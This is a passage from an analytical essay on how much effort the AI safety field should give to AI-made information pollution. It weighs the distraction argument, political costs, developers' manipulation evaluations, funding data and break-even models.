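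- **Environmentalism.** Air pollution contributes to about a tenth of deaths worldwide, so climate change might seem to have distracted people from it. A specialist whom Grunewald cites doubts that it did, because rich countries had largely dealt with air pollution first and poor ones never forgot about it. Grunewald himself found the comparison inconclusive.

The funding evidence is the most useful, because the displacement argument is mainly about resources. Large general foundations funded work on present harms, while Open Philanthropy, which grew out of the effective altruism movement, has directed $336 million to AI safety research, according to a figure cited by Müller and Spielkamp. When the donors are different, a grant to one cause takes little from the other. But Grunewald's evidence ends in 2023 and covers displacement only in the direction that the experiments tested. None of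 his search terms concerned misinformation.

Grunewald concluded that the argument about distraction was itself a distraction. He thought that people who agreed about the size of the risks would soon agree about how to divide their attention, and that arguing about attention can't settle a disagreement about the risks. He is right that k matters more than d for most of the dispute, but people have to set budgets before they agree.

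In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) formalise what they call the "Distraction Argument". Its first premise is that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets executives dominate policy debates, lets companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws for AI that doesn't exist yet. The second premise is that these effects distract from present harms. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it happened, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it would distract anyone.

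Investment in generative AI did grow nearly eightfold in a year, for example, but they think ChatGPT explains that better. More investment could also pay for work on both kinds of risk. California's governor signed several bills on current problems such as deepfakes, and vetoed one about catastrophic risks from the largest models. They conclude that the argument is largely unsupported, though they accept some trade-offs. Removing biased material from training data, for instance, may reduce a present harm without reducing existential risk.

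Their analysis adds little new evidence, since it relies on Grunewald for the claim that interest in present harms has held up. One of the team, Risto Uuk, also works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about existential risk. But their three questions are good, and they also apply to the claim that pollution work distracts from extinction risk. Anyone making that claim would need to show that existential-risk work lost staff, money or attention because of pollution work.

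### Are worries about AI complements?

The writer Zvi Mowshowitz thinks people should generally assume that claims of distraction are false. He argues that hearing about a new danger from AI doesn't usually make people less afraid of its other dangers, and may make them more afraid. He calls the results of the experiments "rather definitive", which is too strong because they tested only how existential warnings affect concern about present harms, not the reverse. He also reads them as showing that existential warnings increase this concern, but only the first experiment clearly supports that.

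Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* reaches a similar view from the opposite camp and claims that work on present concerns would also help against longer-term existential risks. Its example is AI in a nuclear strike system, where a stupid and faulty program is more likely to cause disaster than a superintelligent one. This is convincing for weapons, since making AI reliable reduces both dangers. The overlap is smaller for pollution, because labelling AI-made pictures does not make a nuclear strike system safer.

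Arvind Narayanan, one of the two computer scientists who studied election deepfakes, used to believe that existential risk was a distraction but has since said he was wrong. He thinks that individuals have not lost interest in present harms and that the groups lobbying for action on them have not lost influence. In his view, campaigners on AI safety and AI ethics have often benefited from each other's work since Biden's executive order, although they are generally unwilling to cooperate.

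A halt to the development of more capable models, which some people want because of existential risk, would also slow the growth of some kinds of information pollution, whereas a watermark does nothing to stop an AI takeover. This gives some support to people who would put existential risk first. However, a halt would leave in place the models that already fill websites with junk, and anyone can keep running the open ones.

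Mowshowitz allows some exceptions. People with a fixed budget for reducing risk have to choose between risks, and some short-term fixes stop working as AI gets more capable. Raising too many concerns at once can also backfire politically. If a campaigner lists five dangers, opponents may attack the weakest and ignore the rest. This is a problem with listing information pollution alongside extinction, because the measured harm from pollution is modest so far. A sceptic could point to the 2024 elections, where AI fakes seem to have changed little, and say that AI safety campaigners exaggerate everything.

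### Specialised staff

Displacement is easiest to see among people with rare skills. If a company has 12 people who test its models for sabotage and deception, and managers move two of them to a test for mass-produced falsehood, the company loses a sixth of its sabotage and deception testing until it can hire replacements, so d is 100% for those two people.

For a whole programme, d depends on whom it hires. Suppose a programme employs 40 people, 10 of whom would otherwise have worked on misaligned AI and 30 of whom would have been journalists, psychologists or platform moderators. d is 25%, and the programme is worthwhile only if k is below 4. If only one of the 40 would otherwise have worked on misaligned AI, d falls to 2.5%, and the programme is worthwhile if k is below 40. Even people who believe existential risk matters far more could accept this programme.

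The second kind of programme could do much of the work. Behavioural scientists ran many of the best experiments on persuasion and on correcting false beliefs. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, the agenda about extinction-level danger, even counts "discourse impairment" as a type of risk, meaning that people and institutions fail to assess existential risks from AI together because they have trouble communicating about them. One cause is that researchers may stop sharing their work for fear of spreading dangerous information. But *ARCHES* proposes no technical AI research to prevent discourse impairment, and suggests that social science might help instead.

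The agenda is from 2020, and a researcher who now works on scalable oversight is hardly distracted, because that work is useful for both problems. The objection is strongest against moving experienced engineers to work on watermarks or junk websites, which cryptographers and platform staff could do instead. There seems to be no count of safety researchers who have made such a move, so nobody knows whether d is large in practice. Hiring from outside the field would keep d small, though experienced people would still have to train and manage the newcomers.

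### What "AI safety" comes to mean

Another version of the objection concerns the term "AI safety". If it covers junk websites as well as human extinction, a government can pay for a labelling scheme and claim to have acted on AI safety. A company could count its content moderators as safety staff, and voters who hear the term may think of rules about what they can post.

Mowshowitz thinks the last of these has already happened in the United States. He argues that concerns about AI ethics have made the word "safety" toxic to the Trump administration and to many members of Congress, who are willing to discuss existential risk once someone explains it to them. On his account, concerns about AI ethics distract from existential risk, the reverse of what critics allege.

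In February 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would not work on bias or freedom of speech. In March, Wired reported that a new agreement for the American institute's research partners no longer mentioned AI safety and had dropped work on authenticating content and labelling synthetic material. The American institute also removed "safety" from its name that June.

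It is hard to tell which concern damaged the other. Officials who wanted to help American companies build AI faster had their own reasons to dislike the word "safety", and might have dropped it even if nobody had linked it with misinformation. The British institute went on to fund the largest comparison of AI with human persuaders, so its narrower name did not stop it from studying influence on people's beliefs. Dilution is also easy to remedy. People can say "extinction", "fraud" or "flattery" when they mean those things, and funders can publish separate figures for each, which would be a better use of their time than arguing over who gets to use the phrase "AI safety".

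### The political cost of "misinformation"

Many American conservatives see misinformation research as a cover for censorship. Renée DiResta, a propaganda researcher whom Gary Marcus credits with early warnings, lost her post at the Stanford Internet Observatory in 2024, when the university cut the group back after lawsuits and a congressional investigation. In April 2025 the National Science Foundation, a major funder of American academic research, began cancelling grants on misinformation and on diversity. It said it would no longer support work to combat misinformation if that work could be used to infringe Americans' free speech.

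Three months later, under a heading about protecting free speech, the White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) told the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023). The framework is a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI.

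The instruction has had little formal effect so far. In August 2026, more than a year after the plan, NIST still described the revision as in progress. Meanwhile, in April 2026, it released a concept note on trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure, according to its *AI Risk Management Framework* page. The cancelled grants probably did more damage, because a research team that loses its funding has to lay people off.

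The worry is that Republicans may refuse to work with the AI safety field if they associate it with policing speech, and laws against existential risk would need votes from both parties. The Action Plan gives this worry some support. It removed misinformation from NIST's list of concerns, but it called for research on how AI models work internally and for screening of customers who order synthetic DNA, both of which many people in AI safety want. The administration evidently distinguishes misinformation from these other subjects, so a campaign that combines them could put support for the research and screening at risk.

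However, the same plan shows that the hostility doesn't extend to every kind of fake. Paul Hastings' *White House Releases AI Action Plan*, a law firm's summary, notes that the plan treats malicious deepfakes as a growing threat to individuals, institutions and the justice system, including through fabricated evidence in court. In May 2025 the president also signed a law against publishing intimate images of people, including AI-made ones, without their consent. The House of Representatives had passed it by 409 votes to 2. Politicians of both parties will act against a forgery with an identifiable victim, but many Republicans oppose letting an official body, or a researcher with public money, decide which political claims are false.

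The amount of partisan opposition therefore depends on the remedy. Provenance records, tests for flattery and rules against forged evidence don't require anyone to judge political claims. A public tracker of misinformation does, and it would probably provoke most of the opposition. This is also mainly an American problem, since European law already requires companies to mark AI content. Some of the best remedies are different from what opponents object to, although changing the vocabulary won't fool a determined opponent.

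The cuts strengthen the fifth premise of the case for prioritising pollution work, that extra effort would add something. When a government stops paying for research, the next private grant is more likely to support work that nobody else would have done. But the cuts also make pollution work politically riskier.

### Allies who care about children

Steinhardt expects work on cognitive security to bring AI safety political support. He says child-safety advocates are a powerful coalition in the United States and were the main group that blocked a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. He hopes they will also support independent testing of AI systems. If he is right, d could be negative, because work on a present harm would make laws against larger risks easier to pass.

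The moratorium was part of a budget bill that the House of Representatives passed in May 2025. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Child-safety groups had campaigned hard against it, but so had state attorneys general from both parties, 17 Republican governors and people in the music industry who wanted to keep state laws against AI copies of singers' voices. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, had briefly agreed to a five-year version with exemptions for laws on child safety and people's likenesses. She then withdrew her support and warned that the provision could let big technology companies keep exploiting "kids, creators, and conservatives".

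Child safety clearly mattered to that result, but it would be hard to prove that its advocates were the main cause. The 99 to 1 vote is weak evidence of who changed whose mind, because senators often join the winning side once the outcome is clear. The vote did not settle the issue either. Three weeks later, the Action Plan said that federal AI money should not go to states with "burdensome" AI regulations, as IAPP's *White House unveils AI Action Plan* reports.

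A message test gives some support for starting with concrete harms. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 messages about AI, three on each of six themes, with 1,063 Americans. In each of 15 questions, participants chose the most and least compelling of four messages, which forced trade-offs that separate ratings avoid. Messages about jobs did best on average, and those about children also did well, with the least variation between messages. Existential risk came last overall and was one of the two worst themes for most groups.

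Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and struggle to relate to a danger that nobody has experienced. They also report that searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until August 2025, when the press ran stories about chatbots and suicide. They favour public campaigns on everyday harms as a way to get laws that would also reduce AI's larger risks. Several of them work for organisations that run or advise such campaigns, and they tested only three messages per theme. People may also find a message compelling without acting on it. In focus groups, people cared a lot about jobs but often saw retraining as their own responsibility rather than a political matter.

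Arguments about existential risk can persuade people who attend a talk and discussion on the subject. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports on one such event at Harvard, about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Among the 89 people who answered both surveys, the median estimate of existential risk from advanced AI rose from 50% to 70%. Of those who knew little about the subject, 60% raised their estimates and none lowered them, while among self-described experts none raised theirs and 20% lowered them. The respondents had chosen to attend and were already far more worried than the general public. The result is compatible with the message test, because a public event allows time for an argument that would not fit in a one-line message.

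Neither study shows that information pollution would make a good campaign theme. The message test did not include misinformation. Its closest message was about mental health: "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore". That message did so badly that it pulled down the average for its theme. Trippenbach and colleagues cite a poll in which 77% of Americans worried that AI could stir up political chaos, slightly more than the 71% who worried about permanent job losses. So people are concerned about something close to information pollution, but it isn't clear that they would sign a petition about it.

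A coalition built on child safety has little reason to work on information pollution in general. A parent whose child has become attached to a chatbot may want independent tests, limits on flattery and the ability to sue the company if something goes wrong. Those demands fit Steinhardt's proposals well, and they could improve the assistants that many people rely on for news. They don't require anyone to clean up search results, fund local reporting or keep provenance records for holiday photos. The two causes probably overlap most on AI-made sexual images of children, which most legislators already want to ban.

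Politicians can also satisfy child-safety groups separately. The five-year compromise that Blackburn rejected would have exempted child-safety laws. In December 2025, the president ordered federal lawyers to challenge other state AI laws and asked his advisers to draft a national AI law with the same exemption. If child-safety groups accept such an exemption, supporters of laws on synthetic content lose their help. Some members of the coalition would oppose work on information pollution outright, because the conservatives whom Blackburn wanted to protect include people who think technology companies have censored them in the name of fighting misinformation.

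## How much of AI safety's effort it should get

A foundation or AI safety team that accepts all five premises of the case for priority still has to ask whether its next $1 million or next researcher would achieve more on information pollution or elsewhere. Ranking problems by what extra money or staff would achieve can give a very different order from ranking them by size.

### Why a large problem can deserve little extra money

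Donors in effective altruism, the movement that paid for much of the early work on AI safety, often split the question into three factors:

good per extra dollar = (good done per 1% of the problem solved) × (% of the problem solved per 1% more resources) × (% more resources per extra dollar)

How much effort a problem should get depends on its scale, tractability and neglectedness. Neglectedness falls as total spending on the problem grows, since an extra $1 million is a 10% increase for a field that spends $10 million a year and a 0.1% increase for one that spends $1 billion.

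Suppose one problem does 1,000 units of harm and gets $1 billion a year, while another does 100 units and gets $10 million. For both, 1% more funding solves another 0.1% of the problem. An extra $1 million raises the larger problem's funding by 0.1%, which solves 0.01% of it and prevents 0.1 units of harm. The same amount raises the smaller problem's funding by 10%, which solves 1% of it and prevents 1 unit of harm, ten times as much.

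The share of effort should also depend on people's skills. An engineer who can find sabotage in a model's code is probably no better than anyone else at running a local newspaper. So AI safety could reasonably leave most of information pollution alone, even if it is a very large problem.

### What 272 experts thought

The best evidence on scale is the survey of 272 experts that Saeri and colleagues ran in late 2025. The MIT catalogue's pollution category appears there as "loss of consensus reality". Asked to pick up to three risks that worried them most over the next five years, 21.6% of the experts included it. Dangerous AI capabilities got the same share. Weapons and cyberattacks came top with 26.8%, followed by power centralisation and large-scale disinformation. If the experts had picked at random from the 24 risks, each risk would have got about 12.5% at most.

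The severity ratings give less support for prioritising pollution. Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, dividing 100 percentage points among five levels of harm from "negligible" to "catastrophic". "False information", a separate category, came fifth. The experts gave it a 12.8% chance of catastrophic harm by 2030 if nobody takes extra precautions, compared with 21.5% for dangerous capabilities. But the average severity of the two was almost the same, at 3.44 and 3.49 out of 5, because the experts expected more harm from false information at the levels below catastrophe.

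Saeri and colleagues show the severity of pollution itself only in a chart, but a range for one figure can be worked out from their text. They also asked the experts to imagine that governments and companies took "pragmatic" precautions, and the experts still gave all 24 risks at least a 5% chance of catastrophe. Pollution wasn't among the five risks that stayed above 10%, so its chance must be between 5% and 10%, compared with 12% for dangerous capabilities.

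Pollution may rank higher among top concerns than by severity because everyone could choose it as a concern, including people who hadn't studied it. Overreliance on AI also ranked higher among the concerns (eighth) than by severity (twentieth). Saeri and colleagues suggest that risks outside people's own field may stand out more to them, or that the severity scale misses some of what worries them.

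"Catastrophic" also covers very different outcomes. Besides a loss of more than $100 billion, it includes more than a million deaths and a "global breakdown of truth and trust". An expert could therefore give pollution a high chance of catastrophe without expecting it to kill anyone. One expert justified a high rating by adding up the cost of disagreement in general, including trade wars and the war in Ukraine, which have causes that have little to do with AI. Another, commenting on false information, thought the extra harm "has a ceiling", because people have limited information diets and already get plenty of misinformation from television. This is close to the sceptics' argument about demand.

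The categories don't match the arguments in this debate very well either. The definition of dangerous capabilities includes persuasion, manipulation and deception, so part of what worries Jacob Steinhardt is in the category with the highest chance of catastrophe. The result gives some support to work on cognitive security, and much less to work on junk websites.

Saeri and colleagues didn't ask how tractable each risk was. In their two scenarios, pragmatic precautions cut the chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities by about 10 points, but this may not mean that the risk is especially tractable, because a risk that starts high has further to fall. If precautions halved every risk, one that started at 20% would fall by 10 points and one that started at 10% would fall by 5, even though both were equally tractable. Some experts may also have been thinking of precautions that were already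 under way. Saeri and colleagues say their design can't separate these explanations.

Specialists also tend to give higher probabilities of disaster than forecasters with good track records do, and people who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may be unusually worried. Both could inflate all the figures, so the comparisons between risks are probably more reliable than the percentages.

### What developers and regulators chose

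The closest thing to pollution in developers' risk frameworks is manipulation, on which companies have made different choices.

In the trial version of its framework, from late 2023, OpenAI tracked four categories of risk: persuasion, cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction and model autonomy. It graded each from "low" to "critical". When it assessed GPT-4o in August 2024, it graded persuasion "medium" and the other three categories "low".

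OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dropped persuasion and has only three tracked categories. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* explains that, to be tracked, a danger must now be plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says the company will deal with persuasion through its Model Spec (a document on how its models should behave), restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

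Persuasion's absence from OpenAI's list is weak evidence that the risk is small, because the conditions for inclusion would rule out almost any harm that builds up slowly, even one that eventually became very large. Persuasion might fail those conditions because the effects measured so far were neither immediately disastrous nor irreversible. In experiments, one conversation moved opinion by several points, and most of the effect later wore off.

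Fortune (2025) reports that some outsiders praised OpenAI's new framework for its clearer categories, while others criticised the removal of persuasion. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a critique on LessWrong, objects to dropping persuasion entirely and argues that a company can't protect itself by preparing only for dangers it can describe in detail. That is a reasonable worry about new abilities, but tracking every vague danger would soon take up all of the testers' time.

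Google DeepMind (2025), by contrast, added a "critical capability level" for harmful manipulation, meaning a level at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without further safeguards. It covers models that people could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour substantially in high-stakes situations. A representative told Axios that the company had developed new tests with human participants.

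Google DeepMind (2026) describes how these tests work. Researchers measure participants' attitudes, then randomly assign them to a condition with no AI, a model with explicit steering, or a model without it. They then measure attitudes again and check whether behaviour has changed. They assess both how well a model manipulates people and how readily it tries, because a model could be bad at manipulation and still attempt it often.

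Google still called its capability level for harmful manipulation "exploratory" in March 2026. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, published on 17 April 2026, keeps harmful manipulation as one of three misuse risks, alongside cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but it gives makers of the most advanced models a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign it have to assess four named risks, including manipulation. If a risk is unacceptable, they have to add safeguards and assess it again until it is acceptable, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. OpenAI signed the code in 2025, so it has promised to assess manipulation in Europe even though its own framework no longer tracks persuasion.

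Under the code, companies should also look for other systemic risks to public health, safety and fundamental rights. A regulator could perhaps use that clause to ask about information pollution, which would be hard to fit into a framework based on what a single model can do.

Once these rules require large companies to test for manipulation, a grant for the same tests adds less than it would have in 2023. A grant to check the companies' results, or to test models whose makers haven't signed the code, probably adds more.

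### Who pays for the work now

No reliable total exists for spending on either AI safety or information integrity. AI companies don't publish comparable figures for their safety spending, and people disagree about whether a local newspaper's budget counts as spending on information integrity.

Some individual commitments give a rough idea of the size of AI safety funding. In early 2025, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) offered about $40 million for technical safety research in a single call for proposals. The British government started what became its AI Security Institute with £100 million in 2023. In October 2025, the OpenAI Foundation said it would commit $25 billion to health and "AI resilience". It didn't say how it would divide the money, but even a small share for AI resilience would make older estimates of safety spending out of date.

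Money for information integrity comes from more varied sources. In 2023 Press Forward, a group of American donors led by the MacArthur Foundation, promised more than $500 million over five years for local news. The Knight Foundation committed $50 million in 2019 to research on how technology affects democracy. Meta says it has put more than $100 million into fact-checking since 2016. The US State Department's Global Engagement Center, which worked against foreign propaganda, had a budget of roughly $60 million a year.

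Several of these funders have since pulled back. The Global Engagement Center closed in December 2024, after Congress let its authority lapse. Meta announced the end of its American fact-checking programme a few weeks later, and the National Science Foundation cancelled grants in spring 2025.

The United Nations also regards the problem as neglected. The University of Zurich's *The Crisis of Information Integrity* reports that the UN's 2024 risk report ranked misinformation and disinformation third in importance among 28 global risks. They also ranked second or fourth among the risks the world was least prepared for, depending on whether one reads the report's chart or its table. But a lack of preparation doesn't prove a lack of money. The obstacles the UN named were gaps in data, accountability and communication, and more grants would help with only some of those.

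People close to AI safety don't seem to have given the subject much attention. The *Misinformation* topic page on the EA Forum, the main discussion site for effective altruism, lists about 40 posts since 2019. In 2022 a user asked on the forum whether misinformation was a serious and tractable problem, and got eight comments. A sceptical essay by Dan Williams got 63 points in February 2024. A post from the month before, which called disinformation a "threat multiplier" for global catastrophic risks, got 2. Votes partly reflect how well people write and how well known they are, so they are only a rough sign of interest.

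How neglected pollution is depends on which spending counts. Suppose each doubling of the money spent on a problem does the same amount of good as the last, and that a doubling for pollution is worth one ninth as much as a doubling for the rest of AI safety. The best division of a combined budget then gives pollution 10%. (In symbols, w ln x + (1 − w) ln y is greatest when x is a share w of the total.)

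Suppose AI safety has 100 units to spend, other people already spend 20 on pollution, and pollution should get 10% of the total. The total is 120, so pollution should get 12. It already gets 20, so AI safety should add nothing. But if 15 of those 20 units go to local news and fact-checking, and the most valuable work is testing chatbots, only the other 5 count. The total is then 105, pollution should get 10.5, and AI safety should contribute 5.5. If the other funders cut their 5 units to 2, AI safety should raise its contribution to 8.2.

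So two people can agree about how important pollution is and still disagree about whether AI safety should spend anything on it. Although the numbers are invented, people do disagree in this way, because most of the money they cite as evidence that the field is crowded goes to work unrelated to how chatbots behave.

### A break-even case

A donor who cares only about catastrophe could compare two grants of the same size. Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe is 5%, and one percentage point of that comes from information pollution making society's response worse. The first grant would remove 2% of pollution's effect, which lowers the risk by 0.02 percentage points. The second would cut the underlying danger by 0.5%, for instance by paying for better tests for sabotage. The second grant is slightly better because its cut applies to the whole 5%, which lowers the risk by 0.025 percentage points.

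To match the direct grant, the pollution grant would have to remove 2.5% of pollution's effect. In general, if R is the total risk and s is the part that pollution accounts for, the pollution grant has to achieve R/s times the percentage reduction that the direct grant does. That ratio is 5 here, and it rises quickly if pollution accounts for less of the risk, as the table shows.

| Part of the 5% risk due to pollution | Share of pollution's effect the grant must remove to break even |
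|---|---|
| 1 point | 2.5% |
| 0.5 points | 5% |
| 0.1 points | 25% |
| 0.02 points | 125%, which is impossible |

Nobody has measured which row is closest to the truth. The direct grant's 0.5% is also a guess, because no one knows how much a year of work on sabotage reduces the chance of catastrophe. But the direct grant has the advantage that its value doesn't depend on how much pollution contributes to the risk.

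The pollution grant would also reduce present harms like fraud, and whether that makes up for its smaller effect on catastrophic risk depends on what "catastrophe" means. The direct grant reduces that risk by 0.005 percentage points more, or 1 chance in 20,000. If the catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people alive, the direct grant saves 400,000 more lives on average, and it would be hard for a single grant against fraud and slop to match that. If the catastrophe would kill a million people, one of the thresholds Saeri and colleagues used, the difference is 50 lives, and the present benefits could easily be worth more. People who value future generations would put the 400,000 figure far higher.

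### How timelines change the comparison

Forecasts of when AI will match people at most mental work differ by decades. Many people in AI safety expect it soon, and they often conclude that there's no time for slow social projects. Sometimes they are right. A new institution may need ten years to earn the public's trust, and it will do little good if governments make the crucial decisions about AI within three.

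Suppose, using invented numbers, that a labelling programme would remove 4% of pollution's effect but take six years to start working, while a test for flattery would remove 1% almost at once. If 80% of the danger falls within those six years, the programme helps with only the remaining 20%, so it removes 0.8% of the effect and the test is better. If only 20% of the danger falls within those years, the programme removes 3.2% and is clearly better.

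A donor who thought both cases equally likely should still choose the labelling programme, because it is worth 2% on average and the test 1%. With these numbers, the test becomes the better choice only if the donor is more than about 92% sure of short timelines. This assumes the programme is four times as effective once it works, which is optimistic for labels. Even so, a fairly high chance of short timelines isn't always enough to rule out slow projects.

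Short timelines can also make work on information more valuable. Officials would have less time to check what they read and fewer chances to correct mistakes, and they may rely heavily on whatever AI assistant they have. Direct work on misaligned AI may also not be finished in time. If short timelines reduced the direct grant's effect in the break-even case from 0.5% to 0.3%, that grant would save only 0.015 points, while a pollution grant that worked quickly would save 0.02.

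Long timelines also both strengthen and weaken the case for early work on pollution. They leave time for slow remedies to work and for any self-reinforcing damage to accumulate, which makes an early start more useful. But they give newspapers, platforms and schools time to adapt without help from AI safety. Better AI might also make some remedies much cheaper to build later, in which case a donor could do more good by waiting. Saeri and colleagues chose a five-year horizon, which leaves out most of these slow effects, so their ratings may understate pollution for anyone who expects a long transition.

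### Three positions

**Information pollution could be a full priority.** On this view, it should be one of AI safety's main programmes, with perhaps a tenth or more of the field's staff and money. The best reason is that good public information helps with every danger, including ones nobody has thought of yet. A society that can agree on facts copes better with both sabotage and pandemics, while a method for detecting sabotage is no use in a pandemic. One expert in the survey warned of losing "the coordination mechanisms that prevent species-level catastrophes". The work also does some good even if no catastrophe ever threatens, and American funders have left gaps by pulling back.

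The argument that reducing AI-made information pollution helps with every danger assumes that this pollution accounts for a large part of society's failures to respond. The history of vaccines and climate policy suggests that interests and party loyalty usually matter more. If reducing information pollution does help with every danger, that is also a reason for people who care about every danger to fund it, since it would be odd for AI safety to pay for most of the preparation for pandemics.

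People who would leave information pollution to others would give it almost no specialist safety staff, though they might accept a test that takes little effort in a company's risk framework. They can point to the modest harm so far, the larger sums that other donors spend on news and fact-checking, and the political trouble that the subject causes. They can also argue that safety researchers don't control the most useful ways to reduce it. Two experts in the survey thought that firms that put AI into products had more power over pollution than firms that build general-purpose models, because product firms choose who can use a system, its defaults and where its output appears.

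However, the others may not do the work. Platforms have little to gain from removing slop that raises their activity figures, and several public bodies have stopped trying. Distinguishing builders from deployers also helps less than it might seem, since OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are both. Journalists can report that a popular assistant flatters its users or misleads them about its maker, but they can't retrain it.

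**AI safety should prioritise only the information pollution that affects decisions about AI.** This work would include testing whether assistants give officials and engineers accurate advice about AI risk, finding ways to prove that a leaked safety result is genuine, developing evidence that rival governments could both accept when they check each other's compliance, and keeping the field's own journals and forums usable. It would exclude most slop, holiday photos and celebrity fakes. A few per cent of AI safety's effort would probably be enough, partly because some of the work is already under way as research on flattery and scalable oversight.

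This position seems the best supported of the three. It keeps the part of the argument that connects most directly to AI catastrophe, and it uses skills that few people outside safety research have. It also avoids much of the political downside, because checking whether an engineer's assistant is honest doesn't require anyone to judge what voters post.

The boundary is hard to draw, though, since voters choose the officials and read the same polluted web as everyone else. If a treaty on AI needed public support, widespread confusion about the facts could prevent it even if every expert had perfect information. A sceptic could also say that some of this work is ordinary alignment research under another name, so calling it a priority changes little. Calling it a priority would matter more for work that alignment teams don't already do, such as protecting leaked evidence.

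A fairly cheap experiment could help choose between these positions. Researchers could give officials and AI company staff a simulated warning about a dangerous model, let half of them investigate it with clean search results and half with results full of machine-written junk, and compare how many in each group reach the right decision. If the junk made no difference, it would be hard to justify spending even a few per cent of safety effort on cleaning up what decision-makers read. A large difference would be the first direct evidence that pollution weakens the response to AI risk.
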